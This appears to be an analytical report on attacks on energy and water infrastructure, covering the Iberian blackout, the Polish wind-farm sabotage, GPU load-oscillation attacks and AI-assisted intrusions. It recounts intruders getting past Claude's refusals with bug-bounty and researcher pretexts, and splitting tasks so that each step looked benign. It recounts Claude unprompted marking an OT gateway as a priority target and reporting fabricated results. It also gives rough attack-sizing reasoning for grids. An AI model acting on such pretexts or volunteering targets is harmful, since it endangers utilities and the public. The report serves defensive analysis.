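| 12:33:16 | solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
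| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | automatic devices cut off pumps and then consumers |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco open |
| 12:33:24 | the remaining direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:30 | the voltage in mainland Spain reaches zero |

Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect themselves. In this case, each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power. It also left the lines more lightly loaded, so the lines produced more reactive power. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining plants, some of which then disconnected too, so protecting one owner's equipment made conditions worse for the others.

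Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. The government inquiry records a Spanish plant disconnecting at 443.8 kilovolts, after the voltage had exceeded what plants had to withstand. Less than 9 kilovolts therefore separated a legal voltage from one at which generators could disconnect. Some disconnected earlier than they should have, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements and that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the early events disconnected. Missing data is part of the reason. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of its earlier factual findings, says the panel had significant difficulty getting good records from several Spanish companies.

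The automatic cuts to consumption did not help either. They are designed for when generation drops below demand and grid frequency falls, and they cut demand in steps until the two match. Spain's devices worked as designed, going through all six steps of consumer cuts in under two seconds. But this failure involved high voltage, and cutting demand also unloads the lines, which the government inquiry concluded may have pushed the voltage even higher.

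Operators had almost no chance to intervene. At 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and the rest might have held the voltage down. Engineers had disconnected some of the unused reactors earlier, when the voltage was dipping, and reconnecting them by hand took longer than the time left before the blackout. They had also called on another power station to control voltage in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

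heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* draws the lesson that automation must replace manual switching. For voltage control this seems right, and it need not give attackers a new way in, because a reactor can respond to the voltage at its own terminals without any network connection. The panel also wants operators to look into centralised voltage control, however, and a central controller that can command reactors across a region would be a valuable target.

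Many people suspected an attack at first. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of one in the organisations it examined, and ENTSO-E's chairman, Damian Cortinas, said in October 2025 that nothing in the European findings pointed to one (Insurance Journal, 2025). The final report's main conclusions concern voltage control, generator behaviour and regulation. The Spanish search went back only seven days and relied on companies to take part voluntarily, and some of them did not collect their activity records in one place. The investigators also found weak logins and poor segmentation between office and plant networks, but no sign that anyone had exploited them. A well-hidden intrusion is therefore conceivable, but it would be an odd explanation for the blackout, because voltage problems had occurred on the grid all morning and on other days that month.

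### Restarting a dead grid

Ukrainian crews only had to close breakers, because the rest of their country's grid was still running, but Spain and Portugal had to restart theirs. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. A few, mostly hydroelectric, can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these stations to create small separate grids, called islands, then gradually add customers and generators, keeping supply and demand equal, and finally join the islands.

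Spain also had help from neighbours that still had power. France re-energised a substation at Hernani at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and Morocco began to help at 13:04. Operators joined the first large islands at 17:49. They had restored about half of demand by late that evening and 99.95 percent by seven the next morning. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations during the restoration. Portugal started two of its own plants and received power from Spain from 18:36. Portugal finished restoring its grid at 00:22 and Spain at 04:00, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026).

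Some plants required to provide a black start could not run stably until power arrived from elsewhere. Distribution companies could not control some substations remotely even after the supply returned, and had to send people out. Control centres and field crews had trouble reaching one another by phone. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure.

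The blackout affected nearly 60 million people. It stranded passengers on trains and, according to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), disrupted telephone and internet service. The telephone disruption also mattered for restoring the grid, because the people doing that work relied on telephone networks that themselves needed electricity. The cost of the blackout is still in dispute, and the oil company Repsol has claimed €120 million from power firms (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

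### A model of networks that depend on each other

The physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues set out a simple model of such mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), published in *Nature* in 2010. The simplest version has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has a partner in the other network, and if either partner fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

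Consider first a single network in which links join nodes at random, with an average of four links per node. Some accident removes nodes at random and leaves a fraction p of them. Let S be the share of all the original nodes that still belong to one large connected part. A node belongs to it if the node survived the accident and at least one of its links leads into the connected part. On average 4S of its links do, and the chance that none does is e^(−4S). Therefore:

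S = p × (1 − e^(−4S))

When S is very small, the right-hand side is roughly 4pS. A large connected part can therefore exist only if 4p is greater than 1, so more than a quarter of the nodes must survive. As the accident removes nodes, this part shrinks gradually and disappears when about 75 percent of them are gone.

With two mutually dependent networks, a node needs a link into the connected part in its own network, and its partner needs one too. The bracket therefore appears twice:

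S = p × (1 − e^(−4S))²

For small S the right-hand side is now roughly 16pS², which is much smaller than S, so a small connected part cannot sustain itself. The equation has a nonzero solution only if p is at least about 0.614. The pair therefore collapses when an accident removes about 39 percent of the nodes in one network. Just before the collapse, 31 percent of the original nodes still work together. In a single network with the same damage, 54 percent of the original nodes would still be connected.

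The collapse happens in rounds. If the accident removes 40 percent of the first network, 53 percent of the original network remains connected. Every node in the second network whose partner is outside that connected part fails, which reduces the second network's connected part to 43 percent. This takes more nodes out of the first network, which falls to 39 percent, and then the second falls to 36 percent. The losses get smaller for a while but continue until nothing is left. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a later review, treats this abrupt collapse as the main difference from single networks.

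Buldyrev and colleagues also found that two interdependent networks are more vulnerable to random failures when their links are distributed less evenly. The opposite is true of a single network, which withstands random failures better when a few nodes have very many links. Roughly, the reason is that a well-connected hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, which is easy to lose.

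### Where real grids differ

The 39 percent figure is a poor guide to when a real grid will fail. By 12:33:18, when collapse was already close, Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation, roughly a tenth of the 25.6 gigawatts of demand that Digital Substation reports for the moment of the blackout. The generators that failed next were still connected to the grid until its voltage caused them to disconnect. The model does not include voltage or power flow, so it cannot represent this kind of cascade.

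In other ways the model is too pessimistic. It counts every separated fragment as dead, but the Balearic Islands lost their cable to the mainland during the collapse and kept their power on with local power stations. The separation from France also protected the rest of Europe. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) studies a version in which small fragments can keep working. Real dependence is also often partial, since a telephone exchange may have batteries and a hospital a generator. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) covers partly dependent networks, where failure becomes gradual again if the dependence is weak enough. The basic model also leaves out repair crews and batteries that run out after four hours.

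Mutual dependence can make a system fail suddenly, at a level of damage that each part could survive alone. This warning is only qualitative, and estimates for an actual grid require simulating its physics. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study, published in *Joule* in December 2026, that simulated billions of possible triggers on the European grid. The study found that the risk of blackouts could rise as the grid approaches zero carbon emissions. It also found that spending an extra €1.1 billion to €2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce that risk, which would raise Europe's spending on its power system by about 2 percent.

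### What an attacker would need

The file that crashed eight million computers was small and, unlike Industroyer, contained no attack code. But an outsider could not simply have sent it to those computers. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects such files from tampering, and concludes that an intruder could not have used the bug to run programs or gain extra privileges. CrowdStrike has an interest in this conclusion, though it says others reviewed the work.

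To repeat the outage on purpose, an attacker would probably have to break into a supplier's release system, as Sandworm did to spread NotPetya. The break-in is the main obstacle, so an AI model that found a way in would help much more than one that only wrote code faster, which would save little time. The damage could then be much worse than in 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, customers' data was intact, and they were told how to recover their machines by deleting one file. That fix would not work after an attack with a wiper, which destroys data.

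The Iberian blackout would be harder to copy. Six days earlier, on 22 April, high voltage had also made Spanish generators disconnect, but the grid held. The outcome on the 28th depended on which power stations were running, how heavily the lines were loaded, and protection settings at many private sites, some of which did not follow the rules. An attacker who disconnected the same plants on an ordinary day might not have caused a blackout. An attacker with lasting access could wait for a worse day, but would still need a way to command many plants at once. That would most likely be through a shared control centre or a common supplier, because the wind and solar plants that disconnected first were spread across several provinces.

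## Poland, December 2025: attacks on wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, intruders sabotaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The same day they attacked a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat homes. No customer lost electricity or heat. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the operation the first major coordinated attack on many small generators. Earlier attackers had targeted control centres and large substations.

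### What the intruders disabled

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a small, unstaffed substation. The company that runs the local distribution network monitors the substation from its control room through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a device that sends readings and receives commands.

According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, every affected farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that was exposed to the internet and let users log in with only a password. Some gateways had also contained serious vulnerabilities for long periods. Investigators could not determine which weakness the intruders used, because the intruders reset every gateway and erased most of its logs. Companies in the industry often use the same account and password at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the intruders access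 to several farms.

Behind the gateway, most of the equipment still had the default passwords from its manufacturer or installer.

| Equipment | Normal job | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
| RTUs | connect the substation to the network operator's control room | loaded corrupt firmware or deleted the files |
| serial converters | connect older equipment to the network | reset them, changed the passwords and made them unreachable |
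| protection relays (two cases) | detect faults and trip breakers | deleted files the relays need to start |
| operator-screen computers | show the state of the substation on site | ran a wiper called DynoWiper |

Better settings would have prevented some of this. Where an operator-screen computer had a different password, the intruders failed to guess it and the machine survived. Some of the RTUs could check that new firmware carried the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had switched the check on. Even if it had been on, an attacker could have bypassed it through a flaw in that version.

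The sabotage was at least partly automated. Devices at a substation stopped working in the order of their network addresses, and when the attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network.

The farms kept generating because an RTU only reports data and relays commands, while the turbines and solar panels have their own controllers. The network operators could no longer monitor or command the farms, but there was no outage. The attackers who hit Ukraine in 2015 also ruined the devices that relay commands, but they opened the breakers first. According to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos could not tell whether anyone had tried to send operating commands to the Polish equipment, and noted that doing so would take detailed knowledge of how each system was set up.

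CERT Polska believes the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but concludes that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives a second-hand figure of about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for the affected capacity, or 5 percent of the country's output.

### The two heating plants

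The larger heating plant serves nearly half a million customers. An intruder was in its network by March 2025, showed interest in machines with "scada" in their names, and in July stole the database that holds the organisation's passwords. CERT Polska thinks this was probably the same intruder who was active there late in the year, but could not fully confirm it. On 29 December the attackers sent DynoWiper to computers across the network. Security software detected the wiper when it began to alter decoy files, and stopped it on more than 100 machines. ESET, which makes that software, found three versions of the wiper from the same day, apparently because the attackers rebuilt it each time it failed.

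The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did have a physical effect, shutting down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at about seven in the morning. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. The incident became public only in August 2026, with CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

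The investigators needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in. The distribution company communicated with equipment at energy sites over a private mobile network closed to the public internet. The intruders took over the cellular router at one of the wind farms and used it to enter this network. The network's settings allowed any connected device to contact any other, including a PLC at the heating plant that still had its default password. The intruders used that PLC to reach the plant's control network.

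The intruders explored the plant's systems for a week, including a Sunday and Christmas Day. On the morning of 29 December they apparently switched the plant's main PLCs to "stop" and set passwords that locked the staff out. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups while the intruders were still connected. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

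The intruders got in through a PLC that was not exposed to the internet, so scans that count exposed devices would not have found it. CERT Polska asked other organisations with similar private networks and learned that the unsafe setting was common in Poland. It believes the same is true abroad.

Ginter and colleagues' count of attacks with physical consequences omits the Polish attack, but the count predates the news of the turbine shutdown, which would probably qualify as a physical consequence.

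### Who did it

CERT Polska attributes the attack to Static Tundra, a group reportedly linked to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service (The Hacker News, 2026). ESET attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos attributes it with moderate confidence to Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

They disagree partly because they looked at different evidence. CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers the intruders worked through largely matched those used by Static Tundra, a group not publicly known to have carried out a destructive attack before. ESET compared the malware and found that DynoWiper skips certain folders and treats large and small files differently, much like a wiper that Sandworm had used in Ukraine a month earlier, and that it was distributed in a similar way. CERT Polska also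 compared DynoWiper with earlier Sandworm wipers, but judged the similarity too slight to settle who carried out the attack.

ESET suggests that another group may have broken in and then handed the victims over to Sandworm, as it saw a different group do in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska found the Static Tundra pattern both in the initial break-in and in the connections the intruders used to deploy the wiper and damage server disks. That doesn't fit a complete hand-over very well, unless the two groups shared equipment. All three organisations point to groups tied to the Russian state, but it remains unclear which service gave the order.

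### Whether AI wrote the malware

Investigators judged that LazyWiper, one of the two wipers, was partly written by AI. The attackers used this script against the manufacturer, not at any energy site. CERT Polska noticed that the function that overwrites files differed from the rest of the script in structure, coding style and indentation, and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The function also overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting the whole file.

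This evidence is reasonable but circumstantial, since it rests on the script's style and nobody has published a record of the attackers using a model. CERT Polska is also inconsistent about how much of the script a model wrote, referring to a single function in one place and to most of the script in another. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, lists LazyWiper as AI-generated, but it cites CERT Polska, so its listing isn't independent confirmation.

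CERT Polska made no such judgement about DynoWiper, the program the attackers used at the farms and the larger heating plant. AI therefore seems to have contributed very little. Overwriting files is simple to program, and Russian groups had written many wipers without AI. Its effect on attribution may be more interesting, because CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in LazyWiper's code that could link it to a group.

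### How much power an attacker would need to remove

The Polish grid could have withstood the loss of all 30 farms. The most basic limit on how much generation a grid can lose comes from its frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe when generation matches demand. The heavy rotors of conventional power stations turn in step with that frequency. When some generation is lost, the rotors at first supply the missing energy, which slows them down.

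Suppose the grid loses an amount of power ΔP, and its rotors store energy E. The energy in a rotor depends on the square of its speed, so losing 2 percent of the energy slows it by only about 1 percent. The grid loses a fraction ΔP/E of its stored energy each second, and the frequency falls by half that fraction. If f0 is the normal frequency, then:

initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

For a loss of 3 GW and 1,500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a plausible round figure for the Continental European grid, the formula gives 50 × 3 / (2 × 1,500) = 0.05 Hz per second. For a loss of 1.2 GW, the reported capacity of the Polish sites, it gives 0.02 Hz per second. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics and add little or nothing to the stored energy E, so the frequency falls faster when they replace conventional stations.

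European rules use 3 GW as the reference incident for Continental Europe, the largest sudden loss that its fastest reserves must cover. This is roughly the loss of two of the largest nuclear reactors at the same moment. Power stations and batteries that provide this reserve measure the frequency themselves and raise their output automatically, and all of the reserve must be running within 30 seconds. If it rises steadily to 3 GW over those 30 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 Hz, to 49.25 Hz. Automatic devices start to disconnect consumers at 49 Hz, which leaves a narrow margin of 0.25 Hz. The margin is wider in practice because many motors draw less power as the frequency drops. Slower reserves take over during the next several minutes, bring the frequency back to 50 Hz and free the fast reserve for another loss.

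Three gigawatts is the output of 300,000 household solar inverters of 10 kilowatts each, all running at full power. An inverter converts the current from the panels into the kind the grid uses, and most new ones connect to the internet. Europe has several million rooftop systems, so 300,000 is a plausible number. If weak sun halved their output, the attacker would need 600,000, and the attack would not work at night because the panels produce nothing.

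The attacker would also have to switch them off within seconds. If the shutdown took half an hour, the slower reserves would replace each batch as it went offline. Breaking into hundreds of thousands of homes one by one, through different routers and makes of inverter, looks hopeless on that schedule. The realistic route is through a company that already controls many devices, such as a manufacturer that can send updates or an aggregator that pays households to let it adjust their equipment. The attacker would then need only one or a few break-ins instead of 300,000, but would have to use the company's system without rehearsing, since a rehearsal would reveal the plan.

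Removing 3 GW through wind and solar farms would take far fewer break-ins. If the 1.2 GW figure is right and most of it belongs to the 30 Polish farms that intruders got into in 2025, those farms average about 40 megawatts (MW). At full output, 75 farms of that size would produce 3 GW. Losing more than 3 GW would not necessarily cause a blackout, because automatic cuts to consumption might stop the fall in frequency. A grid can also fail after a smaller loss, as the Iberian grid did because of high voltage.

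### Data centres and other loads

An attacker can also upset the balance by changing demand. HSToday's *How Hacked Water Heaters Could Trigger Mass Blackouts* describes simulations at Princeton University in which hackers controlled thousands of home water heaters and air conditioners. The attacker would again have to compromise many devices. A data centre, by contrast, has a large load in one place and rents its computers to people it doesn't know.

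*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) assumes that the attacker is an ordinary paying customer who rents GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The customer alternates between heavy computation and idling, so that the power the GPUs draw rises and falls. Ji and colleagues showed on real hardware that this can happen thousands of times a second, and ran laboratory tests with solar inverters. In July 2026, news coverage of the study presented the attack as an imminent danger, and *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described it as using hijacked cloud accounts, which the study does not assume.

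Their most precise results concern a 1-MW local power system that gets 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels. When 1,000 GPUs changed their load together, the unwanted frequencies in the current reached 46.8 percent of the main one. The system's damping ratio, which is positive if a disturbance dies away, fell to −0.27, so disturbances would grow. A thousand GPUs can account for much of a 1-MW load, so this is a severe test of a very small grid. The blackout in the headlines, which affected more than 80 percent of a large power system, happened only in an extreme simulation, after protective equipment had disconnected computing loads. *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (The Next Web, 2026) included the same caveat at the time.

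There is also good reason to doubt that such fast swings would reach a national grid, because a data centre's power equipment largely absorbs them (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Rented Oscillations*, their paper, studies slower swings, up to about five a second, which pass through this equipment and can disturb the rotors of large generators. In the paper's scenario, an attacker uses forged identities or stolen card details to rent many machines, then runs inefficient AI training on all of them in step.

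Alexakis and colleagues simulated the effect on a stand-in model of Saudi Arabia's transmission network. In the simulation, megawatt-scale power swings pushed generators' control systems to their limits, which amplified the disturbance. With permission, they also ran a small real-world test on part of one of the world's twenty most powerful supercomputers. The supply voltage in their laboratory, about a kilometre away, swung by 0.2 volts in time with the computing. This confirms that the effect can travel outside the building, though a swing that small would do no harm.

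The same study suggests that the problem can arise without an attacker. In a modelled data centre where a single training job used all the AI computing, total demand swung by 58 percent of its average. Spreading the work over many unrelated jobs cut the swing to 12 percent, because their peaks rarely coincided. But when three large jobs made up 40 percent of demand, the swing was 29 percent. Even uncoordinated jobs can peak together. Two that start in step and repeat 0.9 and 1.2 times a second, for example, are out of step after 1.7 seconds and back in step after 3.3. Alexakis and colleagues propose that data centres adjust the timing of jobs so that the swings cancel. This would protect against both accidental swings and attacks, but would slow the computing somewhat.

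### Physical sabotage

This is a complicated way to attack a grid, and Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues that crude methods remain more dangerous for now. It cites two attacks in Germany at the start of September 2026. At a substation near the Jänschwalde power station in Brandenburg, saboteurs caused two short circuits on high-voltage lines and forced one generating unit to shut down temporarily.

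Hours later, an attack near a substation at Rommerskirchen, in the Rhineland, disconnected five coal units with a combined capacity of 4.2 GW. The grid operator said consumers' supply was unaffected, according to *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (The Insider, 2026). *Sabotageangriff in Bergheim* (Schmalenberg, 2026) reported that the saboteurs had used pyrotechnics. Three units were soon running again, but full operation was not expected until the following week, according to *Drei Kraftwerksblöcke laufen wieder* (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, 2026).

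That 4.2 GW of capacity is well above the 3 GW reference, and the grid kept running. The units may have been producing less than their capacity, so the incident does not prove that Europe can lose 4.2 GW of generation without trouble, but it does show how much capacity one physical attack can remove. By contrast, the Polish intruders spent weeks inside the farms' networks and sabotaged 30 sites, but did not stop any of them from generating.

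But software attacks are easier to repeat than physical sabotage. Dragos stresses that small energy sites often share a standard configuration, so a method that works at one may work at the rest. A saboteur has to travel to each substation and risk arrest there. German police detained a suspect on 8 September, a week after the substation attacks, whereas the intruders who attacked the Polish sites worked remotely. Martin Braun of the Fraunhofer research institute says in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026) that deliberate attacks could black out individual regions for a long time, but that a lasting nationwide blackout would be far more difficult. An attacker would need to hit many places at once to cause one, and software has the clearest advantage in that kind of attack.

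Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that physical sabotage takes more power generation offline with less preparation, while software attacks reach more sites. The Polish attack also shows a weakness in repeating the same automated steps. A changed password was enough to save some machines, and one failure could end the automated attack on a whole group of devices. An attacker whose tools could diagnose such a failure and try something else would lose fewer targets.

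## Monterrey, January 2026: an intruder uses AI models against a water utility

In January 2026, an intruder with such tools was in the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, in northern Mexico. When a program failed, the intruder had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, rewrite it within hours. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the case as an early real-world example of an attacker using commercial AI tools to find and target OT.

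### How the intruder divided the work

In late February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of the intruder's files from a campaign against Mexican public bodies that had begun in December. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the campaign hit at least nine organisations. Gambit asked Dragos to examine the attack on the water utility, and Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

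Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools. GPT models from OpenAI processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, so the intruder did not need the newest model for that work.

The main tool was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules mapped networks, collected passwords, read databases and moved from one machine to another, using publicly available techniques. Claude kept revising it as results came back. A separate program for commanding hacked machines went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours. Nobody timed a human team on the same job, but the estimate is easy to believe for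 code that recombines published methods.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The intruder first pretended to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws, and then gave Claude a detailed playbook. According to SC Media, Claude objected to requests to delete logs and command histories, which an honest tester would have little reason to make, but the intruder got past this by posing as an authorised researcher. Particle News' *Researchers* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said they had disabled accounts tied to the operation. The campaign had ended by mid-February, so the bans may have come too late to protect any data.

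### The gateway the intruder had not asked for

The intruder asked Claude for a general survey of the office network. On one internal server, Claude found vNode, software that passes data between control systems and office systems and lets people monitor and control equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude classed the server as high-value because of its relevance to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. The intruder had not told Claude to look for OT and showed no real knowledge of it.

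A single password protected the web page. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists that combined default passwords with guesses specific to the utility, and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. The attempts failed, evidently because the right password was not on the lists. If the utility had kept the default password, as the owners of the Polish wind and solar farms had on most of their equipment, the intruder would probably have got in. The harm the intruder could then have done depends on which commands the utility allowed the gateway to pass on.

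The intruder gave up on the gateway and went back to stealing data. SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of vendors' bids from the utility. That is far fewer than the 195 million taxpayer records the campaign reportedly took elsewhere, but a later attacker might learn from the bids which contractors install the utility's equipment.

### What the models added

Claude identified the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, and Dragos says that mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer. The identification probably mattered more than its speed, because this intruder wanted data and would quite likely have passed over an unfamiliar industrial server. Many more criminals steal data than attack pumps, so if models routinely point out control systems to data thieves, utilities will face attempted attacks from people who would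 never have looked for those systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the American water sector's information-sharing centre, also warns that AI is enabling more people to target OT.

The models gave the intruder no new techniques and no control over the plant. Dragos concluded in May 2026 that current models offered no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that attackers were not yet using AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

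Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need such monitoring. At Monterrey, though, prevention worked, since a password that Claude could not guess kept the intruder out. The advice is still reasonable, because a burst of failed logins is easy to spot on a monitored network and the next utility's password may be weaker. But the cheaper lesson for a small utility that can afford only one improvement is to change default passwords and keep such login pages out of reach of ordinary office computers.

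### ZionSiphon: sabotage code that could not work

ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was much more ambitious but much less competent. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) dates the first sighting to 29 June 2025, five days after the end of a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. In April 2026, Darktrace, which sells AI-based security products, reported that the code contained the names of Israeli water facilities, instructions to raise chlorine doses and water pressure, and a hidden message that read "Poisoning the population of Tel Aviv and Haifa". Darktrace recognised that the program was unfinished. It still saw evidence that attackers were increasingly experimenting with industrial malware, according to SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities*.

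Dragos' *ZionSiphon* dismisses the threat. The known bug in the malware's targeting stops it from acting, but Dragos argues that fixing it would not help, because the code behind it is also broken. For instance, ZionSiphon checks that it has reached a desalination plant by looking for programs and folders that do not exist anywhere, and Dragos thinks an AI model probably made them up. Making the malware usable would take months of research and probably a break-in at the intended plant. CyberScoop's *Dragos* reports that the company counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that can threaten industrial control systems.

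*ZionSiphon*, by Nozomi Networks, another seller of industrial monitoring, explains why guesswork fails here. A controller that uses the Modbus protocol stores its settings as numbered values, but the numbering has no standard meaning, so the same position might hold the chlorine dose at one plant and a tank level at the next. The ZionSiphon malware uses a value's size to guess what it represents. The makers of Industroyer2, by contrast, built the details of their target's network into the program. Nozomi also notes that a pump designed to add 2 parts per million of chlorine cannot add 1,000. That limit prevents only an extreme overdose, and a plant still relies on its sensors, automatic shut-offs and operators to catch a smaller one.

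The companies mostly agree about the code but not about how seriously to take it. Dragos complains that the publicity diverts defenders from proven intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that US officials say has infiltrated American infrastructure. Nozomi suspects that the malware is a mock-up. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds that ZionSiphon works as ordinary Windows malware, and suggests that its makers may have wanted people to find it and be frightened. An Iranian origin is plausible, but anyone could have inserted the slogans.

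Dragos is right about this sample, but the sample is a poor guide to what AI can write now. Its developers finished it by June 2025 using the models available then, and they apparently had little skill themselves. By August 2026, government agencies were warning of attackers who tested AI-assisted tools against PLCs, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

The two cases also differ in how much feedback the attackers got. At Monterrey, Claude could see what had failed and adjust the next version. ZionSiphon had no connection back to its makers, who seem to have had no plant to try it on. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade article, reports the view of John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, that obscurity once protected industrial systems but attackers can now get the missing knowledge on demand. That seems right for general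 knowledge, such as what a gateway does, but no public manual gives a particular plant's Modbus numbering. An AI agent already inside the plant's network might be able to work it out, which makes the failed login attempts at Monterrey more worrying than ZionSiphon.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Four months before Monterrey, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to do most of the work in a larger campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of these targets.

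The group built a system that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a login, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators said they worked for security firms that were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

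Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests and does not define a unit of work, so the figure is rough. A high percentage also doesn't mean the AI was in charge. In the example, the person contributed only a few percent of the time but decided whether the attack went ahead.

Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

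Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. In its report, Anthropic names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that outsiders could use to check its account. It also argues that defenders need models like Claude, which it sells. But a company gains little by inventing a failure of its own safeguards, and admitting that Claude made up results is unlikely to help sales.

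### July 2026: agents scan Taiwan's energy companies

The next well-documented campaign, against Taiwan's government, came closer to infrastructure. Dream, an Israeli security company, described it in August 2026 in *Inside a multi-agent AI framework used to compromise government entities in Asia*. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers ran 12 waves of intrusion over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

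CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream on how the system adapted. In sessions called "Learning Cycles", it searched vulnerability databases and published security research for techniques suited to its target's systems. It also corrected its own mistakes during the operation, which the automated sabotage in Poland could not do.

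The operation then expanded to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the system was scanning them for configuration errors, exposed administrator pages and exploitable flaws. Such a scan can show an attacker where to break in, but nothing in Dream's wording suggests that the agents reached a control system. Several accounts exaggerate the scan into a break-in. SecurityBrief Asia writes that the operation "moved into" these organisations, and CBINEWS says the attackers breached them.

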